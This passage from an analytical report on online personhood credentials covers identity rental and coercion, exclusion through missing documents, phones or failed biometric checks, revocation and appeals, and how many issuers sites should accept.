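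Verified bank accounts are for sale too. Criminals use "mule" accounts, which belong to someone else, to move stolen money. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes shops that sell bank, PayPal and Stripe accounts that have already passed identity checks. Banks know their customers' names, so this trade is evidence that knowing who holds an account isn't enough to prevent its sale.

Other accounts are stolen. Fortune (2026) reports that during the 2026 football World Cup, the company HUMAN Security found more than 12 million compromised streaming accounts on the dark web, worth nearly $220 million. That is about $18 each. A thief can copy a streaming password but not a key locked inside a phone's chip, so personhood credentials should be harder to steal in bulk.

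### The price of a false crowd

Suppose an attacker needs n identities that work, and sites ban a share q of those the attacker rents before they are of any use. The attacker has to rent n/(1 − q) identities. At a rent of r each, this costs

n·r / (1 − q)

If a review site bans 20% of rented identities in time, a seller who wants 200 flattering product reviews must rent 250 identities. A campaign that is 2,000 votes behind in an online vote with 100,000 participants needs 2,001 extra votes from people who would not otherwise have taken part. At the same ban rate, it must rent about 2,500 identities.

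| Price per identity | 200 reviews | 2,001 votes |
|---|---|---|
| $0.26 (a US phone number, where the site asks for no credential) | $65 | $650 |
| $1 (a social media task) | $250 | $2,500 |
| $13 (an account-fraud task) | $3,250 | $32,500 |
| $25 (the median for all tasks on RentAHuman) | $6,250 | $62,500 |

If a personhood credential costs $13, both attacks become fifty times more expensive than they are with phone numbers. That price would protect a free month of a $10 streaming service, but it may not protect the reviews. A seller who makes $10 on each sale recovers the $3,250 cost of the fake reviews after 325 extra sales. The campaign would pay $32,500 if the vote decided how to spend $1 million.

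The attacker can also spread the cost across many products. A broker whose 200 surviving identities each review 50 products pays $65 per product, the same as with phone numbers. The site can prevent this by limiting how many reviews an account may post. If it also got better at spotting rented accounts, and banned 90% of them before use instead of 20%, the 200 reviews would cost $26,000.

The rent depends on who is eligible. If anyone in the world can vote and people accept the 36 cents from the Indonesian example, the campaign pays 2,500 people about $900 in total. If only residents of one city can vote, it may have to offer far more than $13 each to find that many willing people.

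Large attacks are also harder to keep secret. If each recruit independently has a one in 1,000 chance of reporting the scheme, the chance that nobody does is 78% with 250 recruits but only 8% with 2,500. The organisers of the vote would probably learn of the larger fraud, but with unlinkable credentials an informer could identify only their own vote, so the organisers might have to rerun the whole vote.

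### Making credentials harder to lend

Short expiry turns a sale into a rental, because the buyer needs the original holder again at each renewal. This raises the attacker's costs, but it also makes honest holders renew just as often. Idena's accounts required a new test every few weeks, and its pools still grew.

Letting people replace a credential makes buying one riskier, because the seller can enrol again and cancel the copy the buyer paid for. It also helps victims of theft. However, replacing a credential requires another trip to an Orb or a town hall, and the buyer can avoid the risk by paying only after each use.

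Hardware binding keeps the secret in a phone's chip, so a buyer can't copy it to a server. If chips had held the keys, Idena's operators could not have collected them from their recruits' phones. But they could have supplied the phones, or asked recruits to install an app that forwarded requests, as in Paul Moore's relay attack on the EU's age-verification app. Hardware binding also makes holders depend on phone makers and shuts out people with unapproved devices.

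Penalties deter people from lending their credentials only if lenders can be caught. If the rent is r and the chance of being caught is d, the penalty has to exceed r/d to outweigh the rent. For a $13 rent and a 1% chance, the penalty would have to exceed $1,300, which is severe for someone who needed the $13. A site that sees only a pseudonym can't tell the issuer whom to punish, so catching more lenders usually means weakening unlinkability.

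Porcelli describes two cryptographic penalties that need no investigator. One reveals the holder's identity after too many uses in the same place. The other lets a buyer steal the seller's secret, so the seller risks losing more than the use they sold. Both are still proposals, and both could punish someone whose phone has malware.

Warnings achieved little at Idena. From December 2020, its software displayed watermarks during the tests to alert recruits who didn't know whom they were working for. The pools kept growing, and Idena dropped the watermarks in August 2022.

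Per-site limits burden honest users the least. If a site counts each person once, Alice can't rent out her place there and also use it herself. Every site that counts people should therefore have such a limit, but it deters only people who value their place. Someone who never writes reviews, for example, loses nothing by letting a stranger use their place to write one.

### Face checks and what they reveal

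To confirm that the person using a credential is the one who enrolled, a site or issuer has to check that person's body again. World launched Face Auth for this purpose in September 2024, and it compares a new selfie with the stored Orb image (Haig, *Worldcoin Pilots 'Face Auth' Account Verification To Prevent Fraud*). According to a press release in The Manila Times (2024), the comparison takes place on the user's phone.

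This protects the user's privacy, but the check runs on a device that a lender or buyer may control. World acknowledges in its white paper, quoted by Ohlhaver and colleagues, that there is "no absolute assurance" that the phone is running the right code.

*BioBind* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) reports that a newer World draft moves the comparison to an enclave, a sealed area of a cloud server. The holder can't tamper with the comparison there, but their face images have to leave the phone. The stronger check therefore requires more trust in whoever built and runs the server.

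BioBind tries to avoid this tradeoff with a certified camera that signs a concealed record of each new capture. The holder's phone then takes about two seconds to prove in zero knowledge that the face matches the one from enrolment. No server receives the face image at this stage, but every holder needs access to a certified camera, and the enrolment station still processes the original image. BioBind is a prototype, and its face matching missed 1.8% of attempts to enrol again by people in a test database who had changed their appearance.

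Even a perfect face check can't stop people from willingly lending their credentials, because they can look into the camera and then let someone else take over. Suppose a site requires a ten-second check every day. Paying lenders $2 an hour for this would add about 17 cents a month to the cost of each rented identity, while a million honest users would spend 83,000 hours a month on the checks. Repeated human tests don't determine who controls the accounts, and Maleki and colleagues explicitly allow for hired and coerced people in their model of such tests.

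Checking more often that the same person is using a credential leaves less time to hand it to someone else, but if the check runs on a server, it also gives the operator a log of when each person was online. This may be acceptable for a vote that distributes millions of dollars, but is excessive for a product review.

### When the holder has no choice

An attacker who uses coercion may pay almost nothing for other people's credentials. An employer could tell 500 employees to review its products, or a local official could enrol a village's residents and keep their phones. A trafficker who has taken someone's passport can take their phone as well. Face checks don't help if the coercer can make the holder look at the camera, and penalties for lending would fall on the victim.

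Unlinkability protects Alice from sites and issuers, but not from an abusive partner who can unlock her phone. The phone produces the same pseudonym she used before, so her partner could visit a support forum, find out that she has an account and perhaps read her messages. The forum can reduce this risk by also requiring a password that she doesn't keep on the phone.

Alice can regain control if the issuer lets her cancel the old credential and get a new one without the phone. She has to reach the issuer alone, and the partner may notice that the old credential has stopped working. An online vote can offer some protection by letting people vote again and counting only their last vote. This doesn't work if the coercer keeps the phone until voting ends.

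Some voting systems prevent people from proving how they voted, so a vote buyer can't check whether the seller kept their promise. Ohlhaver and colleagues point out that these systems don't stop a seller from handing over their key, which lets the buyer cast the vote directly and removes the need for proof.

### Which issuers are most exposed

The risk depends partly on what else a holder gives up along with the credential.

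| Type of issuer | What makes lending easier | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Holders can pass on tokens without giving up their wallet | Only people in the state's register can lend, and handing over the whole wallet is dangerous |
| Biometric company | It enrols people worldwide, including many who came for a payment | Sellers can reclaim the credential, and the company can require face checks |
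| Platform | Buyers can take over a whole account for cents | The platform may notice a change in behaviour |
| Vouching network | A family or community leader may control several members' phones | People who know the holder may notice |
| Regular meetings or tests | Operators can pay people to attend | Operators have to pay them again each time |

Platform accounts are the most exposed, since a seller can hand over an old account and open another. State credentials are probably the hardest to buy outright, because few people would give a stranger a wallet that can also prove their identity to a bank. But this advantage disappears if the holder uses the wallet to obtain anonymous tokens. The holder could sell thirty tokens without giving the buyer their phone or name, and Porcelli concedes that a site can't distinguish sold tokens from those the holder gave to their own software.

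States are also in the best position to coerce people on a large scale. A ministry could order 50,000 employees to lend it their credentials for an online campaign. Every credential would belong to a real adult, so comparing the number of holders with the population would not reveal the coercion.

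## People who cannot get a credential or lose it

The checks that make credentials hard to duplicate or rent also leave some real people without one. Some are never eligible, perhaps because they have no papers or no phone. Others are eligible, but the issuer refuses them by mistake. Some lose the phone that holds their credential or have it stolen, and the issuer revokes the credentials of others.

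The harm of not having a credential depends on how sites treat people without one. Having to solve a CAPTCHA takes a few seconds, but being unable to open an account may mean losing a customer, the chance to apply for a job or a say in a local vote.

### People without papers

About 800 million people, one in ten worldwide, have no official identification, according to the World Bank's *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* (Eichholtzer, 2026). That is down from 850 million in 2021 and a billion in 2017. More than half of them are children whose births were never registered, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. Fewer than 400 million adults therefore lack identification, and this is the better figure for votes and petitions open only to adults. But unregistered children usually have trouble proving their identity to a registry office when they grow up.

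Most of these adults live in poor countries. About 80% of adults in Sub-Saharan Africa have identification, but in nine countries there the share is below 70%. In Niger, the gap between men and women is 20 percentage points. Biometric Update's *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011, World Bank says* reports that the most common obstacles are the cost of the document and the journey to get it. A free government credential could still exclude someone who can't afford the bus fare to the office that issues birth certificates.

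Far more people have papers but no identification that works online.

| What people lack | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| Official identification | About 800 million | 850 million (2021) |
| Access to a digital ID for online use | Over 2.8 billion, of whom 1.8 billion are adults | 3.3 billion (2021) |

"Access" in the second row means that a government-recognised system is available to the population, whether or not people have signed up. Such systems are now available in 89 countries. In those the World Bank surveyed, only about 32% of adults said they owned an online ID, and 23% had used one. In Vietnam, 70% own one but fewer than 20% have used it. The number of people without an online ID is therefore well above 2.8 billion.

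A biometric company or a vouching network could enrol many of these people, since neither requires a passport. That is the best argument for having such issuers. But these issuers can help only people who can reach an Orb or know an existing member, and who have something to store the credential on.

### People without a phone of their own

Nearly every scheme keeps the credential on a smartphone. GSMA, the mobile operators' association, reports in *The State of Mobile Internet Connectivity 2025* (2025) that 4.4 billion people, 54% of the world's population, used the internet on their own smartphone at the end of 2024. In low-income countries, only 53% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone of any kind, according to ITU's *Over four in five people worldwide own a mobile phone* (2025).

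In low- and middle-income countries, 71% of men and 61% of women have a smartphone. The gap is widest in South Asia, where women are 40% less likely than men to own one. Many countries also require identification to register a SIM card. In the World Bank's survey, about 41% of adults without identification said they couldn't buy one.

Another 710 million people go online with a device that belongs to somebody else. If five relatives share a phone, it has to store a secret for each of them, and whoever can unlock it may be able to use all five. A phone that allows only one credential would leave four of them without one.

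Phones are also becoming less affordable. By the end of 2025, an entry-level handset cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of a month's income, and 76% in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to GSMA (2026). Memory prices more than tripled between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, largely because AI data centres were buying so much memory. The AI boom is therefore raising the price of the phones people need for proof of personhood, while also making more people want it.

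Eichholtzer calls the dependence on expensive phones "the smartphone trap" and suggests printed QR codes, wallets on SIM cards and wallets in the cloud. Benin is building a national ID around a QR code that works offline. These are good ways to prove identity to a clinic, but they work less well for personhood credentials. A printed code can't compute a new proof for each site, so every site would see the same code and sites could use it to match their records. Anyone who photographed the code could also use it. A cloud wallet can compute the proofs, but its operator may then see every site the holder visits. A SIM with enough computing power would avoid the problems of both, though it would give the phone company control over another part of the system.

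A library or post office could let people use a terminal with a cheap smart card that holds the secret. This would cost more than a QR code and require a trip for every use, which is tolerable for a yearly vote but not for a forum people use every day.

### Food rations in Jharkhand

The best evidence on wrongful refusal comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. Households there buy heavily subsidised grain from licensed dealers, some of whom used to record sales that never took place and sell the grain elsewhere. To stop this, the state began requiring a household member to confirm each purchase with a fingerprint, which a machine in the shop checked against Aadhaar.

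In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied the change with a randomised experiment covering about 15 million beneficiaries. They randomly assigned 87 subdistricts to introduce the machines early and 45 to introduce them later, then compared what households in each group received.

Requiring fingerprints didn't by itself reduce how much grain went missing. For the average household, the main effect was slightly more trouble at the shop. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card before the experiment received about 10% less.

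The state then used the machines' records to work out how much unsold grain each dealer should have had, and cut new deliveries by that amount. Corruption fell sharply, but dealers who had already sold the missing grain now had too little for their customers, and households bore between a fifth and a third of the cut. At some point during the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their rations.

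Muralidharan and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between corruption and exclusion. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, the economist Jean Drèze and colleagues called that summary misleading. They argued that the crackdown on dealers was short-lived and didn't change their diagnosis of "pain without gain". The experiment supports that diagnosis for the fingerprint requirement by itself, which harmed some households and saved no grain. The later savings were real, but they came from how the state used the data, and the evidence for them is a comparison over time, which is weaker than a randomised one.

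Some of this applies to websites. The average effect in Jharkhand hid serious losses among the minority who had not completed an earlier administrative step. A site could easily miss similar losses if it measured only its total number of users after introducing credentials. Jharkhand also required a fingerprint at every purchase, so each visit was another chance to fail. A credential that needs one biometric check at enrolment should exclude fewer people than one that requires a face scan at each login.

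The stakes are usually much lower online. Someone who can't post on a forum doesn't go hungry and can often use another forum. This is no longer true if employers, banks and benefit offices all start to accept the same credential as the normal way to get access.

The cheating in Jharkhand was also different. Dealers stole from real beneficiaries, and checking the beneficiaries' fingerprints was an indirect way to catch the dealers. A uniqueness check directly checks the person who might enrol twice, so it is more likely to have some benefit to weigh against the exclusion it causes.

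The harm would also be harder to measure, because a website has no list of the people who gave up at the enrolment page. In Jharkhand, researchers could use a list of everyone entitled to grain to visit households and ask what they had received.

### Whose fingers, faces and eyes fail

Biometric systems can wrongly exclude people in two ways. In a false match, the system mistakes a newcomer for someone already enrolled, so the issuer refuses them as a duplicate. In a false non-match, it fails to recognise an existing holder at a later check and locks them out. A group may be badly affected by one error and hardly at all by the other.

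Most of the evidence on differences between groups concerns face recognition. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that most of the face recognition algorithms it tested performed differently across groups. When comparing one photograph with another, many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times more false matches for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. False matches were also more common among women than men, and among the oldest and youngest people. False non-matches differed much less, usually by less than a factor of three.

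The larger of these two differences matters for a uniqueness check. If a system wrongly refuses 0.1% of white applicants as duplicates and a second group has a false match rate ten times as high, it will refuse about 1% of that group. The true ratio depends on who else has enrolled, because the system mostly confuses people with others of similar age, sex and ancestry. A group with few members in the database has fewer lookalikes there, so its refusal rate would rise as more of its members enrolled.

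The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to look for shoplifters, and staff confronted innocent customers because of false matches. Regulators banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years, noting that false matches were more common in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities (Federation of American Scientists, *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, 2026).

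Algorithms have improved since 2019. Slides by NIST's Grother show a broad and lasting fall in wrongful rejections across one developer's algorithms from 2017 to 2026, and warn that running an old one is risky. An issuer could reduce this risk by publishing which algorithm it uses and the date of its last update. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* lists each algorithm's error rates by age, sex and race, so an issuer has little excuse for not checking them before choosing one.

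Fingerprint and iris checks fail for different people. In 2018 India's identity agency told the Supreme Court that about 6% of fingerprint checks and 8.5% of iris checks failed. These figures include failures caused by bad scanners as well as worn fingers, but in either case the person leaves without what they came for.

| Group | Fingerprint | Face | Iris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older people | Dry skin and flattened ridges are hard to read | The face may have changed since enrolment | Cataracts or drooping eyelids can hide the pattern |
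| Manual workers | Cuts, chemicals and wear damage the ridges | Little effect | Little effect |
| Disabled people | Some have no usable fingers | Some can't turn or hold their head as instructed | Some have no iris, or can't keep their eyes still |
| People with darker skin | Little effect | Many algorithms make more false matches, and poor lighting loses detail | Little effect, since infrared light shows dark irises well |

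An issuer that offers two methods will exclude fewer people than one that relies on a single body part. India lets people without usable fingers or irises enrol through an exception procedure, in which an official records their other details. Any exception can also be used for fraud, so each one needs a staff member who can see the applicant and refuse them.

Small failure rates produce large numbers of refusals. If an issuer enrolled all of the EU's roughly 450 million residents and its check failed for 1%, it would refuse 4.5 million people, more than the population of Croatia. Retries would not make a bricklayer's worn fingerprints clearer, so allowing everyone three attempts would leave more than the 450 refusals expected if each attempt were independent. If staff spent 20 minutes on each of the 4.5 million cases, the work would take 1.5 million hours, or a year for about 900 people.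 That is feasible for a government with town halls but not for an issuer with only an app and a help page.

### Replacing a lost credential

Alice drops her phone into a river. She loses the secret stored in its chip, so she also loses the pseudonyms she uses on the forum and the other sites. She goes back to the issuer for a new credential.

If Alice loses the phone holding her credential, the issuer's options depend on the records it kept. If it recorded only that she enrolled, it must either permanently refuse her a replacement or give her a second credential without being able to cancel the first. Giving out second credentials this way means anyone could get an extra identity by pretending to have lost a phone. To cancel the old credential, the issuer needs a record that links Alice to it, such as a serial number inside the credential.

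If Alice's phone shows her credential's serial number at every visit, the number can be used to track her. The phone can instead use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the number is not on the list of cancelled credentials without revealing it, though the issuer can still cancel her credential.

Replacing a lost credential also weakens bans and one-per-person limits, as deleting an iris code does at World. Alice's new phone generates a new secret, so she loses her account's history on the forum, and a banned spammer can rejoin by reporting a lost phone. To stop people from signing twice, the petition site could accept only credentials issued before the petition opened, but this would exclude people who had just turned 18 and people who had really lost their phones.

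There are several ways to soften the problem.

| Method | What Alice does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Waits until the old credential lapses, then enrols again | She has no credential in the meantime |
| Backup code | Enters a code she wrote down at enrolment into a new phone | Anyone who finds or buys the code has her credential |
| Trusted referees | Collects pieces of her secret from friends | Enough friends acting together can impersonate her |
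| Second issuer | Uses another credential she already holds | Sites see a new person, and can count her twice |

Expiry needs the least record-keeping, since the issuer only has to record that Alice may not enrol again before a certain date. If credentials last a year and phones get lost at random times, the average wait for a replacement is six months. With monthly credentials it is about two weeks, but everyone has to renew twelve times a year. Blind-signed tokens fit this approach well, because Alice can collect next month's supply.

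A backup code restores the old secret, so Alice keeps her accounts and the spammer stays banned. But it undoes hardware binding. If Alice can move the secret to a new phone, she could also move it to a buyer's phone and keep a working copy.

Referees can each hold a piece of the secret so that, for example, any three of five friends can restore it but two learn nothing. If each friend has an 80% chance of still having the piece and answering the phone, Alice recovers the secret 94% of the time. At 60% each, this falls to 68%. Like vouching networks, the method works worst for people who have few friends with reliable phones. It is also dangerous for someone whose referees are all relatives of an abusive husband.

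The best way to replace a lost credential depends on the site. For a vote, the issuer should keep a record that lets it cancel the old credential, because a duplicate does more harm than a list of holders. For skipping CAPTCHAs, monthly expiry is enough, and the issuer has no good reason to keep a record that links people to their credentials. An issuer that recognises people by their bodies can replace a credential without knowing the holder's name. This is an advantage of World's design for someone who has lost their papers along with their phone.

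### Revocation as a way to silence people

Issuers need to revoke credentials when holders die, lose their credentials or turn out to have enrolled twice. The same power lets an issuer, or whoever gives it orders, exclude people for what they have said. Adler and colleagues list checks on issuers' power as one of four things a system must get right, along with equal access, free expression and robustness to attack.

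Officials have already misused a digital pass against protesters. During the pandemic, people in China needed a green health code on their phones to enter buildings and board trains. In June 2022, bank customers who couldn't withdraw their savings travelled to Zhengzhou to protest and found that their codes had turned red, although they were not infected. An investigation found that officials had turned the codes of 1,317 depositors red, and the authorities punished five people. The case became public because so many people were affected at once and could compare their codes. A single critic whose credential was cancelled would have found it much harder to prove why.

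Revoking the identity data behind a credential could silence many people at once. In February 2023, Nicaragua's government stripped citizenship from more than 300 of its opponents within days.

Unlinkability offers some protection, because a government that dislikes an anonymous writer doesn't know whose credential to revoke. But it could find out if the forum requires a fresh proof every day. Suppose officials suspect 16 people. They could suspend eight of the credentials, see whether the writer stops posting, and then repeat the test on half of the remaining suspects. Four rounds would identify the writer, and ten would be enough for about 1,000 suspects. A forum can make this harder by asking for proof only when someone opens an account, although it would then be slower to notice a stolen credential.

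Short expiry periods make it easier for an issuer to hide that it is silencing someone. A holder can see and challenge the revocation of a valid credential, but an issuer that fails to renew one can blame a backlog. The law should therefore treat a refusal to renew as a revocation, and require issuers to decide by a deadline and give written reasons. Issuers could also publish how many credentials they revoke each month and on what grounds. These figures would expose a purge of thousands of people, but wouldn't show that a single journalist had been removed.

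### What an appeal can change

Someone who believes an issuer has wrongly refused or revoked their credential needs a person with the power to review the case and reverse the decision. The types of issuer differ widely on this.

| Issuer | Where the person can appeal | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Government | A higher official, then a court | Courts are slow, and in some countries they obey the government |
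| Biometric company | The company, then a data protection authority | The company may have no name or photograph to compare |
| Platform | The platform's complaints process and, in the EU, an outside dispute body | Those rules concern accounts, and may not cover a credential used elsewhere |
| Vouching network | Other members or paid jurors | Appealing may cost money, and the jurors may be strangers to the case |
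| Regular meetings | The next meeting | The person has no credential until then |

Governments are better at correcting mistakes, but their advantage is smallest when they revoke a credential to silence someone, because the body that revoked it may also influence the judges. A dissident is probably safer with a foreign biometric company that has no interest in the dispute, even if its help desk is poor.

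Organisers who issue credentials at regular meetings keep no list of holders, so they can't revoke anyone's right to attend the next meeting, and a mistake lasts only until that meeting.

An issuer could give people who contest a refusal a temporary credential while it reviews their case. Attackers would ask for temporary credentials too, so the issuer should grant them only in person and let them expire after a few weeks. This would help most of the 4.5 million people in the example more than a right to sue, because few of them would sue over access to a website.

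### Which issuers people say they would trust

There is little research on what ordinary people want from an issuer. For *Personhood Credentials* (2025), Ide and Sharma of Pennsylvania State University interviewed 23 people about how they would like to enrol and who should run the system. Participants were sceptical, partly because they couldn't judge the risks of a new technology. Their choices depended on whether the issuer was a government or a private company, what data it asked for, and whether they enrolled in person or remotely. They also wanted different standards for finance, health and government than for other services.

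When asked to design a system, participants suggested government supervision of issuers, credentials that expire, and repeated biometric checks to confirm that the right person was using them. Some wanted industry and government to agree on decentralised standards. Participants seemed to want a public authority to supervise whoever issues the credentials, rather than simply preferring the state to companies as the issuer.

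Twenty-three interviews can show what people worry about, but not how many share each worry. Ide and Sharma held theirs online, so people without a device or an internet connection, who have the most to lose from a badly chosen issuer, could not easily take part. The suggestion of repeated biometric checks, which makes sense to someone whose face or fingerprint always scans, also deserves caution because it would multiply the failures of people whose fingerprints don't scan reliably.

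## How many issuers there should be and who checks them

A good reason to have several issuers is that someone wrongly turned away by one can try another. But each extra issuer may let the same person get an extra account. Somebody also has to decide which issuers sites can rely on, and whoever does may become more powerful than any issuer.

### One credential, a few, or any number

Adler and colleagues begin with two extremes. In the first, anyone could collect as many credentials as they liked. No issuer would have much power, because people could easily go to another. Issuers wouldn't need to keep records either, because they would only have to check that each applicant was human. But a site couldn't limit what one person did. In the second, a single issuer would give each person one credential. A site could then count people exactly, but anyone who objected to the issuer's methods would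 have to accept them or go without a credential. Losing a credential would also be more serious, because no other issuer could replace it. The issuer would therefore have a reason to keep records linking credentials to people.

Adler and colleagues favour a compromise they call bounded credentials, in which several issuers each give a person one credential, so someone could hold perhaps three but not a hundred. They also say the limit keeps credentials scarce on the black market, because people hesitate to sell the only one they have. This reasoning works best with a single issuer, since someone with three credentials could use one and sell the other two.

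Extra issuers reduce exclusion but increase fraud. If a single issuer wrongly refused 1% of the EU's 450 million residents, it would exclude 4.5 million people. If three issuers each refused 1% and their mistakes were independent, all three would refuse only 450 people. In practice the mistakes overlap, because someone without papers or a phone has trouble with most issuers. Each extra issuer also adds false identities, since an attacker can exploit a weakness at any issuer a site accepts. Another issuer therefore helps most if it relies on different evidence from the first and checks it just as strictly.

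### When three accounts are too many

If a site allows one account per credential, a person can open as many accounts as there are accepted issuers for which they qualify. If a site accepted 29 issuers (all 27 EU states, World and a vouching network), most EU residents could open only three accounts, and someone with two EU nationalities could open four. Adler and colleagues therefore suggest combining issuers whose eligibility rules don't overlap, such as two states that each enrol only their own residents.

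Three accounts per person do little harm on a forum. A spammer can come back only twice after the first ban, whereas if the forum accepted phone numbers instead, the same spammer could come back indefinitely by buying American numbers at 26 cents each. For a streaming service that gives new customers a free $10 month, three accounts cost at most $30 per person, which the company can allow for in its prices.

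In a vote, three accounts per person can change the result. The campaign described earlier was 2,000 votes behind in an online vote and would have had to spend about $32,500 on rented identities. If the organisers accept credentials from several issuers, the campaign can instead ask its own supporters to vote again with their other credentials, for free. If everyone on the other side votes only once, overturning a lead of g votes takes more than g/(m − 1) supporters who each use all m credentials.

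| Issuers accepted | Supporters needed to overturn a lead of 2,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | Not possible this way |
| 2 | 2,001 |
| 3 | 1,001 |
| 5 | 501 |
| 10 | 223 |

If a vote accepts credentials from several issuers, some people could get more than one and vote more than once. The extra votes would cancel out if both sides cast the same number, but otherwise the result would partly reflect which side was better organised. A binding vote should therefore accept only one issuer for each group of eligible people, and let eligible people without that issuer's credential vote in person. A forum can accept many issuers, because it can gain more from including people than it loses from duplicates.

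### Matching holders across issuers

Issuers could try to avoid this tradeoff by checking whether an applicant already holds a credential from another issuer. Adler and colleagues think this may be possible if the issuers rely on the same document, such as a state identity card. Exchanging lists of card numbers would expose every holder. Hashing the numbers first would help little, because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values and a computer can quickly hash them all.

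Cryptographers have a better method, called private set intersection. Suppose Alice applies to issuer A, which needs to check whether issuer B has already enrolled someone with her card. As with blind signatures, all the arithmetic keeps only remainders, which makes it practically impossible to recover the inputs from the results.

1. A converts Alice's card number into a number x, raises it to a secret power a, and sends the result to B.
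2. B raises what it received to its own secret power b and returns x^(ab).
3. B also sends its list of enrolled cards, each converted in the same way and raised to the power b. A raises every entry to the power a.
4. If x^(ab) now appears on the list, B has already enrolled Alice's card.

Neither issuer sees the other's card numbers, but A learns whether Alice holds B's credential. If A is a government and B is a foreign company, Alice may have wanted to hide this from A. Adler and colleagues note that some people choose one issuer to avoid any relationship with another. A could also check whether a critic holds B's credential, even if the critic had never applied to A. B could prevent this by answering only if the chip in the person's card had signed the request.

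Matching doesn't work between issuers that use different evidence, because nobody can compare an iris code with a card number. Where it does work, it brings back the disadvantages of a single issuer. For example, if a thief has enrolled at issuer B with Alice's card, issuer A will refuse her too. The method is better suited to a credential for one vote, which expires after the count and doesn't affect the credentials people use elsewhere.

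### Buterin's objection to one identity per person

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, defended proof of personhood and later criticised its strictest form. *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (Buterin, 2023) argues that without some form of it, wealthy actors and hostile governments could easily take over online votes, and many services could keep attackers out only by charging prices that poorer users couldn't afford. The essay rates three approaches.

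| Approach | Privacy | Accessibility | Resistance to central control | Security against invented people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social graph | Low | Fairly low | Fairly high | High, if the system is well made |
| Biometrics on ordinary devices | Fairly low | High | Fairly high | Low |
| Biometrics on special hardware | Fairly high | Medium | Fairly low | Medium |

No approach is best in every respect, so Buterin proposed combining them. Biometric issuers would enrol tens of millions of people, who could then vouch for others. Buterin expected biometrics on ordinary devices to work for only another year or two, and the generated faces and documents now on sale largely support his prediction. Social graphs are rated highly secure against invented people, but Buterin conceded that a rich and well-connected person could use such a system to obtain many identities.

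In 2025 Buterin made a more basic criticism. According to Biometric Update, he argued in a new essay that zero-knowledge proofs do not remove the risks that come "specifically from attempting to uphold a one-identity-per-person property". He prefers "pluralistic" identity, in which people can draw on several sources and none dominates.

The threat to pseudonymity arises within a single site. Today Alice can have one forum account under her own name and another for questions about her illness. If the forum allows only one account per person, she has to choose between them, and unlinkability between sites doesn't help her. She is also easier to coerce, because an employer who demands to see her account knows there is only one, so she can't show him a harmless account and hide the other.

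One reply is that the site decides how many accounts a credential allows. The 2023 essay suggested five profiles per person, and Adler and colleagues mention three that nobody can link to one another. Technically, this needs only a small change to the site pseudonym:

N = H(secret, site, period, i)

Here i is a whole number from 1 to k, and the phone proves that i is in this range without revealing i. If k is 5, Alice gets five pseudonyms that the forum can't link to each other. A spammer also gets five, so the forum has to ban each of them to keep him out.

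Buterin doubted in 2023 that sites would be so generous, and also suggested charging each person $N² for N accounts. Five accounts would cost $25 and a thousand would cost $1 million. But an attacker who hired 100 people to open ten accounts each would pay only $10,000 for the same thousand, plus $1,300 in rent at $13 per person. Setting the price also requires knowing how many accounts each person already has, so the scheme still needs a uniqueness check.

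Buterin's 2023 essay contains the best reply to his 2025 one. If everyone can stay fully anonymous, one person can pretend to be ten thousand, and those with the most money can take control. His later argument is strong against limiting people to one account on sites where they talk, and against relying on one issuer everywhere, but it is weak against one vote per person, because a secret ballot already protects voters and people don't need a second vote to keep something like an illness private.

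### Who decides which issuers count

In principle each site chooses which issuers to accept. But the volunteers who run a small forum can't judge how reliable an iris scanner or a civil register is, so most sites would copy a list that somebody else maintains.

The certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the right website already work this way. Many companies issue them, but Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla decide which issuers their software accepts. In 2011 a hacker broke into the Dutch issuer DigiNotar and created false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and it went bankrupt within weeks. They protected users faster than any court could have, but a mistaken removal could ruin an honest issuer just as quickly.

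Browsers and phones also determine which wallet opens when a site asks for proof. People can change such settings but often don't, which is why Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to remain the default search engine in Safari. An issuer whose credential came with the phone would have a similar advantage. Wallet certifiers have less visible power. As long as the EU's rules let users replace their pseudonyms, a wallet can pass certification and still be useless for counting people.

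Sites may also settle on the same issuer without anyone telling them to. Suppose 60% of a shop's customers hold one credential and 50% hold another, but 45% hold both. If the shop already accepts the first, adding the second covers only another 5% of customers and lets 45% claim an offer twice. The shop will probably accept only the first. If other shops do the same, people will stop enrolling with the smaller issuer. DiResta warns of a "personhood oligopoly", in which a few large issuers control access to economic or civic life, perhaps because a payment platform insists on one of them.

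An issuer may try to choose which sites can accept its credentials. As examples of such control, Adler and colleagues cite India, where companies must apply before they can check Aadhaar numbers, and credit card networks that have excluded some online pornography. An issuer that publishes its verification key and uses an open standard gives up most of this power, because any site can then check a credential without asking permission.

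### How the Social Security number spread

Even an honest issuer can become too powerful if more and more organisations demand its credential. The US Social Security number is the best-documented precedent. DiResta recounts that the government introduced it in 1936 to keep records for Social Security payments, and that the paper card was labelled as not for identification.

- In 1943, President Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use the number exclusively whenever they set up a new system that had to identify people.
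- In 1962, the tax authority adopted it as the official taxpayer number.
- In 1970, a new law made banks obtain their customers' numbers.
- Later laws extended it further, and private companies began asking for it because it was convenient and almost everyone had one.

Congress tried to limit the use of Social Security numbers in 1974. The Privacy Act barred government agencies from denying people benefits for refusing to give their number, but it exempted demands based on federal law and many older systems, and it didn't apply this rule to private companies. By then the number had been spreading for three decades, and each new use had saved someone from having to create another identifier.

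Organisations can use the Social Security number to match their records because it is the same everywhere. A personhood credential would prevent this by giving its holder a different pseudonym at each site. But it could still become a condition for things that used to require no proof, and unlinkable pseudonyms don't help someone who can't get a credential.

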